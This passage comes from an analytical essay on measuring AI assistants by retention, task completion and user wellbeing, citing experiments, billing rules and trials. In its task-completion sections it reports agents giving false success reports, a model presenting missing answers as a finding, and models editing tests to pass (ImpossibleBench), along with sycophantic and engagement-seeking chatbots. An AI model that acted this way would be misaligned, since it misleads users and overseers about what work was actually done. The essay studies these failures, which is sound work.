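| 0 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 11 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 13 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 14 | 0 | Only just |
| 0.85 | 15.7, if the user came | −1.7, if the user came | No |

From the first row to the third, use rises by 30% while the user's benefit falls by three-quarters. A company that counts messages sees an improvement, while one that counts returns sees no change, because a return shows only that a visit is worth at least as much as the alternative, not how much more. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing the company varies, use peaks exactly where net value reaches zero, and the user quits if moreishness increases any further.

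Retention gives more warning when some users gain more than others. Suppose that without any moreishness half the users gain 4 from a visit and the other half gain 2. At p = 0.75 the overrun reduces each user's gain by 3, so the second half leaves. The company will notice the departures, but it will count everyone who remains as satisfied, although their gain has fallen from 4 to 1.

Moreish replies can also be better replies. For example, a language tutor's jokes can keep a learner practising. Suppose v rises by 0.4 × p in the example above. The net value of a visit then rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, falls back to 4 at p = 0.75, and reaches zero at about p = 0.88. Slightly moreish replies help this user, but a company that tracks only use would make them much more moreish than is best for the user.

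The model assumes that the reflective side can predict how a visit will go. Someone who opens the app every evening for one quick question, and is surprised each time to find an hour gone, could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also leaves out habit, in which using something today can make a person want it more tomorrow. Finally, it counts the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, which not everyone would accept.

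### What happens when people stop

People may keep returning to a product even if they would feel slightly better without it. The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues tested this for Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, published in 2020. They paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. People in the study valued Facebook, asking a median of about $100 to give it up for the four weeks. Yet those who deactivated reported slightly higher wellbeing, by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views.

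After the experiment, participants used Facebook less and valued it less, so their original asking prices had probably overstated how much it benefited them. But the gain in wellbeing was small, and knowing less about the news was a drawback.

Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for the reasons in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid some smartphone users to spend less time on social media, and the reduction partly outlasted the payments, which suggests that habit is one reason. They gave others a tool for limiting their own future screen time. People used it to cut down substantially without being paid, as a user's reflective side would in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 19 minutes a day for someone who spends an hour on it. They also found that people are only partly aware of these problems,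 so the model probably overstates how well users predict their own visits.

People can also return to a product because others use it, even if they have no problem with self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a 2023 working paper, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students what they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. On average, they wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including them, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Being the only one missing is worse than being on the app, so each student stays, even though many would prefer that the app didn't exist. A private assistant should create less of this pressure than a social network, but a student who believes that everyone else is using AI for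 coursework might pay for an assistant while wishing that nobody had one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a deactivation experiment on chatbot use in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. About half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses.

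Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and two weeks after the break the gap was 0.16. People in that group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked the chatbot. The break had no significant effect on mood, general wellbeing or hours worked, though the researchers didn't measure how much people got done in those hours.

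The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their usual daily minutes of use made no difference. So the people who score highest on a retention metric gained most, on this measure, from stopping. The experiment couldn't assign account age at random, so people with older accounts may differ in other ways.

The main result also needs some caution. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which excluded those who value it most. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, and uneven dropout can distort a comparison. The first loneliness result, at p = 0.03, is also fairly close to the usual threshold for significance. Zhao and colleagues didn't give participants a tool for setting their own limits or ask what they would pay for everyone to stop, so the experiment doesn't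 show how much of their ChatGPT use people would rather cut, or how many use it because others do.

### How a return target could change an assistant

An assistant can bring people back without becoming more useful, most directly by messaging them first. Asking "How did the interview go?" is kind on the day of an interview, but if the message is sent because someone hasn't opened the app for a few days, it mainly serves to raise the number of daily users. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customisable chatbots to send people unprompted follow-up messages, and that guidelines for contractors on the project listed user retention among its aims. Users may welcome such messages, but a visit that follows one is weaker evidence of usefulness than a visit the user thought of, and a company that counts the two together can't distinguish them.

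Memory is harder to judge because it both helps people and makes it harder for them to leave. An assistant that remembers a child's nut allergy and a half-finished job application gives better answers, while a rival would start without that information. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the first effect raises v and the second lowers W, and both increase retention. Someone who stays only to avoid a week of explaining everything again isn't getting any more from the assistant than before. The YipitData figures show that plenty of people do leave, but the dual subscribers already used a second assistant, so switching was easier for them than it would be for most people. If a company let users take their stored memories with them, their decision to stay would be better evidence of the assistant's quality.

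Some people come back because they feel unable to stop, and a retention metric would count them as successes. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 334 Reddit entries in which users described addictive chatbot use. Some were absorbed in role-play, others were attached to a companion, and others couldn't stop pursuing one question after another. The paper attributes the dependence to how easily users get exactly what they want, and it reports symptoms that match the research on addiction. Because the researchers looked for people who described dependence, the study can't show how common it is. It also doesn't show that any company cultivated dependence to meet a target.

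An assistant could also leave an answer unfinished, for example by giving the first three days of a two-week running plan and promising the rest tomorrow. De Freitas and colleagues found that a similar hook prolongs a conversation, but didn't measure whether it also brings people back the next day.

### Agents that work while the user is away

All of this assumes that people have to visit an assistant to get something from it. An agent, an assistant that carries out a multi-step task by itself, can keep working after the user closes the app. In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that ChatGPT's agent could book a doctor's appointment or summarise an inbox without the user being in the app.

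Someone who asks an assistant for a summary of their inbox every morning counts as an active user on 30 days a month. If they tell an agent on the first of the month to email them the summary each morning, they get the same summary with less effort, but they count as active on only one day that month. A worse agent that asked every morning whether to include newsletters would keep them at 30 days, so a team with a target for daily users would have a reason to prefer it.

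The problem is probably greatest at work, where people delegate the most to AI. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are over twice as likely to have ChatGPT do a job or make something for them at work as elsewhere. Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. The public usage data for individual accounts leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it misses much of this kind of work.

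A company could count agents' activity instead of people's visits, but activity can also rise when an agent works badly. An agent that takes three days to do a half-day job adds more agent-workdays than one that finishes on time, just as a search engine that kept failing got more queries. Counting the days on which an agent ran would be even worse. If someone set up a weekly sales report in March and stopped reading it in April, they would count as an active user for as long as the agent kept sending it.

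## Can task completion serve as the main measure?

Of the five metrics, task completion probably comes closest to what most people want from an assistant. Unlike a count of activity, it gives no extra credit for taking longer. An agent that spends three days on a half-day job has still finished only one job, and a user who gets an answer in one visit counts as much as a user who needs ten.

The difficulty with task completion is deciding when a task is done. It can work well as the main measure where someone other than the assistant can check the result, for example by seeing whether a program runs or a parcel has arrived. A company that has only the conversation to go on may end up measuring whether the user was pleased or simply stopped replying.

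### Five ways to decide that a task is done

Suppose someone asks an assistant with access to their email and browser to cancel a gym membership. The assistant's developer could judge success in five ways.

| Test of success | Evidence in the gym example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The user says so | "Great, thanks" | People give thanks for a convincing answer before they know whether it worked, and most say nothing |
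| The user stops asking | No further messages | Someone who gave up looks the same as someone who succeeded |
| A model judges the transcript | The assistant reports that it cancelled the membership | The judge may believe a confident report of work that never happened |
| A program checks the result | An email from the gym has arrived | The program checks only what its author thought of, and the email may confirm a pause instead of a cancellation |
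| The company observes an outside outcome | The gym takes no payment next month | The evidence comes late, and the user may have phoned the gym themselves |

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly overstate how often an assistant succeeds. Let t be the true completion rate, s the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. Then:

measured completion = t × s + (1 − t) × f

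Suppose the judge accepts every success and one failure in ten. An assistant that completes 90% of its tasks will score 91%, but one that completes 10% will score 19%, nearly double its true rate. The same judge can therefore be accurate enough for easy requests and too inaccurate for hard ones. The share of failures the judge accepts can also change between versions of the assistant. If a new version writes more convincing accounts of work it hasn't done, its measured completion rate will rise even if it completes no more tasks.

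### Paying for resolutions

Customer service teams measured task completion long before they had chatbots. A resolution is an enquiry that ends with the customer's problem solved, and a deflection is an enquiry that never reaches a human agent. A chatbot that explains how to return a faulty kettle achieves both. If it keeps repeating unhelpful answers until the customer gives up, it achieves only a deflection. A company can also raise its deflection rate just by hiding its phone number.

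Intercom, a customer service software company, charges businesses $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin, so the bill depends on how Intercom defines a resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help page, says that a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer says the answer helped and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more. Intercom charges even when a frustrated customer reads Fin's answer and just leaves, according to the same page. This contradicts Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, which says that businesses pay only when a customer confirms the resolution.

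Some of Intercom's rules keep failures from being counted as resolutions. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the customer's frustration and hands them to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. But the charge stands if the customer phones the next morning instead. Intercom also charges for a resolution if a customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect details before handing over, and the customer stops replying without giving them.

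Suppose Fin answers 1,000 customers, of whom 300 confirm that the answer helped, 400 go silent and 300 ask for a person. Intercom bills for 700 resolutions, or $693, but the true number of resolutions could be between 300 and 700. Each real resolution cost about $1.16 if a quarter of the silent customers gave up, or $1.39 if half did. The business could narrow the range by contacting a random sample of silent customers a few days later, or by checking how many silent customers phoned.

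The rules also favour guessing over asking. Suppose a customer writes "my order is wrong" and then stops replying. Intercom charges 99 cents if Fin guessed and explained how to return an item, but nothing if Fin's last message asked which item was wrong. A model trained to maximise billable resolutions would therefore learn to ask fewer questions, though the help page covers only billing, not training.

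### Successful sessions at Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, chose a similar metric for the consumer version of Copilot. In an April 2025 interview with Reuters, *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot*, he said he wanted his team to focus on "the rate of successful sessions", or SSR. His division also tracked daily and weekly users and how intensively they used Copilot.

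Bing's engineers found that sessions are easier to count than tasks, but one session may include several tasks. A company has to decide how to score a session in which the assistant finds a good recipe and then converts the quantities wrongly. A success rate, like Meta's depth metric, can also rise just because unhappy users leave.

A high success rate doesn't show that a product is popular either. UC Today's *Copilot's Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* cites an estimate of about six million daily users for Copilot in February 2026, against 440 million for ChatGPT. The article's headline figure is weekly engagement, not a success rate.

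### Judging the finished work

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), published in July, proposes that businesses judge AI by "work accomplished" instead of by seats bought or active users. A business should start with one kind of work, define what "done" means, and measure it in the system where the work happens. It should also record whether each result was ready to use, needed correction or needed a person to finish it. The scorecard's central calculation is:

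cost per successful task = full cost of the work ÷ number of tasks that met the quality bar

The full cost of a successful task includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. Suppose model A costs $0.20 a task and succeeds 60% of the time, model B costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time, and checking each result costs $2 of someone's time. A successful task then costs $3.67 with A and $3.33 with B. The arithmetic is sound, though OpenAI sells the expensive models that this calculation can favour. If a business stopped checking and assumed every attempt had succeeded, A would appear to cost $0.20 a task and B $1.

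The calculation depends on the quality bar, which OpenAI leaves to each business. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI agents on freelance projects, sets the bar at work a reasonable client would accept. Its 240 projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and most came from freelancers who had already done the work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them judge its work at least as good.

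The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a 15.8% success rate for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Because the evaluators open the files, they catch failures that wouldn't show in a chat log. In the first round, 17.6% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. In a later project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture that would have looked like finished work to anyone reading only the conversation. But it had made the picture with an image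 generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI judge that could also open the files. It tuned the judge to match people's overall verdict on earlier models, then tested it on new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.3%. If the judge accepted every real success, then by the formula for measured completion, accepting only about one failure in eight would inflate the scores this much. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a company may be able to use such a judge to compare versions, but not to measure how many tasks get done.

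Detailed checklists have a similar weakness. Mazeika and colleagues found that work could meet every item on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks done by staff at Epoch AI, a research group. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch counts that as failure because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a follow-up test met Epoch's standard for employees either. A company that gave partial credit could report 65% completion even though users had to repair every job.

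Human judgement has limits too. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Evaluators will face more close calls now that the best model succeeds on 41% of projects.

Judging is also slow. Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, so having three people judge 300 tasks would take about 170 hours. A company could judge a weekly sample this way, but not every task. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, so a high score doesn't show that an assistant asks good questions.

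### Twice the code changes

One measure suggested in OpenAI's scorecard is the number of code changes that AI helps to ship. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had set almost the same target. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team has accepted) within a year.

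By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they began using AI, and compared these developers with colleagues whose use hadn't changed. They estimate that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it.

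The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also wrote proportionally more new features and bug fixes. So He and colleagues found no sign of gaming, although they had no measure of what the extra code achieved.

The target didn't measure a change in how the company checked its code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, so quality probably didn't collapse, but developers may not reverse changes that contain security holes or are hard to maintain.

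The company's spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over that period, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. The July figure was low partly because the tool was new to the company. Still, OpenAI's scorecard measures whether each AI dollar buys more work as use grows, and if work is counted in pull requests, each dollar bought much less.

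Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked later stages of the work, closer to the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work independently.

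| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company could therefore report that the same tools had raised output by 180% if it counted commits, or by 30% if it counted releases. Demirer and colleagues think that the stages people still do by hand, such as reviewing changes, hold back the rest of the process. If writing code makes up 40% of the work behind a release and AI eliminates that work, releases can rise by at most two-thirds.

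The study also covered four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may help most.

A metric taken later in the process is harder to inflate with useless work, but it takes longer to collect and depends on more than the assistant. For example, an app can fail because nobody advertised it. For a coding assistant, counting the changes still in use a month later might be a reasonable compromise.

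### How a target can reward unfinished work

An assistant that reports success after failing will do well on any measure based on the conversation. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and got better results by adding a second agent to criticise it as a demanding client would. In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that limited other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Hong and colleagues recognised the mistake, but a user who didn't know the field might have accepted the finding and thanked the assistant.

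Automatic checks make false reports harder, but a model can learn to pass them without doing the work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the evaluation group METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. OpenAI's scorecard, published the same summer, gives a code change that passes its tests as an example of "done".

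Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured how often AI models cheat on programming tests in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They changed the tests to contradict the task instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the cheating, so a company should hide some of its checks from the assistant.

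A completion target can also reward an assistant for avoiding hard requests. Suppose it succeeds on 95% of 90 easy requests and 20% of 10 hard ones, for an overall rate of 87.5%. If it declines the hard ones and the company leaves them out of the count, its rate rises to 95%. Counting every refusal as a failure would fix this but also penalize justified refusals.

There is less direct evidence of avoidance than of cheating, though partial credit can hide avoidance. Hong and colleagues say the 65% scores may reflect success on the easier requirements, since the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer code but only 12% in older code, and the 12% increase could not be distinguished from zero. A team under pressure to produce more pull requests would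 therefore have a reason to avoid older code.

Task completion can mislead when the request itself is flawed. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Shan Chen and colleagues asked five language models to write notes telling people to switch from one medicine to another because of new side effects. The two medicines were the same drug under different names, like Tylenol and acetaminophen. The GPT models complied every time, even though they could match the names when asked. A judge that checked only whether the assistant had written the note would have passed all of these responses. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused nearly all the requests. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

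A bad request can be harder to spot in personal matters. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted sending them. A completion metric would count each of those drafts as a success.

### Finishing the exercise without learning

An assistant can also complete a task correctly and leave the user less able to do the next one. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students practised mathematics with their notes and textbooks, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers and used material from their teachers. They then took an exam without AI.

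| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor that gave hints | +127% | No significant difference |

A company that counted solved exercises would have judged both chatbots a success. Asking the students wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less. The tutor avoided the harm, but its large advantage during the practice sessions didn't carry over to the exam.

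Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 people to complete coding tasks with an unfamiliar software library and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, and averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored higher than those who had it write all the code, though they may already have been more interested in learning. The study was small and gave the quiz right after the work, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be after months on the job.

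AI can also improve learning. In a 2025 experiment by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, 194 Harvard physics students learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group exercises. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to take students through problems one step at a time and had given it worked solutions.

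Someone who wants a tax form filled in may not care about learning how. But a student who asks for the answer to question seven, or a programmer who will have to maintain the code, may need the skill as well as the result. For them, a better test of completion would be whether they can do a similar task without help. A company can't learn this from the finished exercise, but it could offer a practice question a few days later to people who have said they want to learn.

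### Conversations without a task

Some people use an assistant without having a task to complete. Chatterji and colleagues classed 11% of the ChatGPT messages they studied as "expressing", meaning the user neither asked for information nor wanted anything done.

Task completion is a poor measure of some conversations. If someone writes that their father died on Tuesday and that they keep picking up the phone to call him, a judge scoring task completion might prefer a reply with five steps for coping with bereavement, and an assistant trained on those scores could learn to write one. Someone thinking aloud about leaving a job may want a few good questions, but an immediate recommendation would look more complete. A word game can be completed, but finishing it sooner doesn't make it better.

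The company could ask people whether they got what they came for, which lets each user define success. But few would answer, and the question would be crass to ask someone in mourning. The company could also exclude such conversations from the completion rate, but it would need a reliable way to identify them. Vecchione and colleagues found that people often start with work and drift into personal matters, so one conversation may contain both. A classifier might also mistake an angry complaint about a wrong answer for venting, and so remove a failure from the count.

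Microsoft faced this problem with Copilot. In May 2025, a month after Suleyman described his focus on successful sessions, *Microsoft wants its AI Copilot app to lure Gen Z from rivals* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Suleyman wanted Copilot to behave more like an empathetic companion. A successful session with a companion is much harder to define than a successful search for a train time. If a team counts long, friendly conversations as successes, its completion metric becomes a measure of engagement.

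## Can users' wellbeing be measured well enough to steer an assistant by it?

A chat with a companion has no task to complete but, like a request for advice, it can leave someone better or worse off. A company could try to measure this directly by asking people how they are and asking again weeks later. Trials with thousands of participants suggest this works well enough to compare two versions of an assistant. It doesn't yet work well enough to score single replies, and an average can hide severe harm to a few people.

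### Six outcomes that can move apart

Someone might feel cheerful after an evening with a chatbot, be lonelier by the end of the month, and a year later regret taking its advice to leave a job. The table separates the main wellbeing proxies, and its times are approximate.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | When an answer means something |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Ratings of how pleasant and how energetic a person feels before and after a chat | Minutes |
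| Life satisfaction | A short questionnaire about life as a whole, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale | Months |
| Loneliness | Questions about feeling isolated, averaged into one score | Weeks |
| Dependence | Questions about needing the chatbot and being upset without it | Weeks |
| Progress on one's own goals | The gap between a target the person chose and what they did | Weeks to months |
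| Later regret | Asking whether the person wishes they had acted differently | Days to years, depending on the decision |

Progress and regret probably come closest to what people want from advice, but they are hard to standardise because people's goals differ. Diet is one of the easier cases. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week trial with 81 people who logged their meals. It compared a chatbot that used fixed templates with one in which a language model reworded the messages and another in which it also offered counselling. People in a separate test had preferred about 65% of the reworded messages, but the dieters who received them didn't get consistently closer to their calorie and nutrient targets. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

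Most trials end before regret appears. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days and asked whether they regretted what they had told it. Five days may be long enough for someone to regret a disclosure, but it is too short to find out whether, for example, setting a boundary with a sister was a good idea.

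### What the trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. After adjusting for time spent, they found that people who used either voice ended up less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those given a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot.

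Even these small differences may not be real. Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT itself helped or harmed people, because everyone used it. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but so did time spent with other people, and Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain both. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial recruited 2,539 people, so about 61% didn't complete it.

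Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, kept about 95% of their participants by asking much less of them. Each of the 2,302 people, all in the UK, had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. The chatbot had also given the hobby group suggestions, and 60% of that group said they had followed them.

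The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. People who discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group right after the conversation, but there was no detectable difference by the follow-up. About 6% to 8% of participants in every group had developed signs of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, so personal advice didn't seem to raise that risk either. But GPT-4o had an extra filter that removed harmful advice, and most assistants may lack one.

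The trial also shows why asking people whether advice helped isn't enough. Those who followed the chatbot's advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better. But people who followed suggestions about their hobbies reported the same improvement, so the higher rating doesn't prove that the advice works. Advice can even impress experts without producing a measurable benefit. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked AI-written advice on wellbeing above the top-voted replies on Reddit.

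Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of a chatbot's manner rather than its advice. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in the user. The researchers could set the strength of the alteration precisely, and they randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different strengths. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

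| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
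| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

The warmer chatbots lost most of their appeal over the month but left people more attached and keener on AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person followed this pattern.

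The finding of no benefit to emotional health is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. But it comes from comparing warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't rule out a benefit that both provided. Warmth was most appealing at a moderate level, somewhat above that of a typical model released in 2025. A company that chose its model by first-session ratings would therefore have a reason to make it warmer, but couldn't tell from those ratings that users' emotional health hadn't improved.

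A better mood can accompany a worse outcome. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with the neutral one. But they said they were less satisfied with their real-world social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers think participants' friends and family had started to seem less understanding by comparison.

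The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) covers experiments in which AI companions relieved loneliness for up to a week, about as well as talking to a stranger did. But in a two-week trial described in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, 296 first-term university students exchanged daily messages with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen student, or wrote a short journal. Loneliness fell among those who texted a student but not among those who texted the chatbot, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. The student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

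A chatbot built for wellbeing did somewhat better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, the app that used no manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' audit. Students given the app maintained positive feelings such as calm better than the control group did, but it had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger.

Most of the effects in these trials are no larger than 0.2 standard deviations, and many are much smaller. Akbulut and colleagues planned their study to detect differences of 0.30, so it could easily have missed effects like these. An AI company with millions of users can survey enough people to detect them, with thousands in each group. Time and consent are bigger obstacles, because the effects take weeks to appear and Phang and colleagues argue that companies should run wellbeing experiments only on users who have agreed to take part.

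### Heavy users and poor outcomes

The best-known result from the OpenAI and MIT trial is a correlation rather than a randomised comparison. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. Participants chose how long to talk, and people may talk to a chatbot more because they are lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, but that wouldn't account for someone who became lonelier during the trial, for example because a relationship ended in the second week.

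Following people for longer helps only a little. A panel study reported in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* surveyed people every four months. Those who felt isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and those who used them more tended to feel more isolated afterwards. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of Character.AI to lower wellbeing about a year later, through less contact with people, but only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The paper adjusts statistically for the dropouts, but this can't fully replace their missing answers.

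In the 981-person trial, people randomly assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to type. That difference is too small to show how an extra two hours a day would affect wellbeing.

The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues offers better evidence about cause. A two-week break from AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness, so regular use may well cause some loneliness, though probably much less than a comparison of heavy and light users would suggest. A company could reasonably treat very heavy use as a reason to look more closely, but a fall in heavy use wouldn't prove that people were better off, because lonely users who leave may be just as lonely elsewhere.

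### Counting people in serious trouble

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. For a service with a billion weekly users, that would be 700,000 and 1.5 million people.

Nobody could read enough conversations to produce such figures by hand, so companies use classifiers, which are usually language models that label text. Phang and colleagues, for example, published a set of 25 for emotional use of ChatGPT. Their model first checks a conversation for broad signs, such as whether the user seems lonely or dependent. If it finds one, it checks for related, narrower signs, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name. The system keeps only the labels and counts how often each user triggers them.

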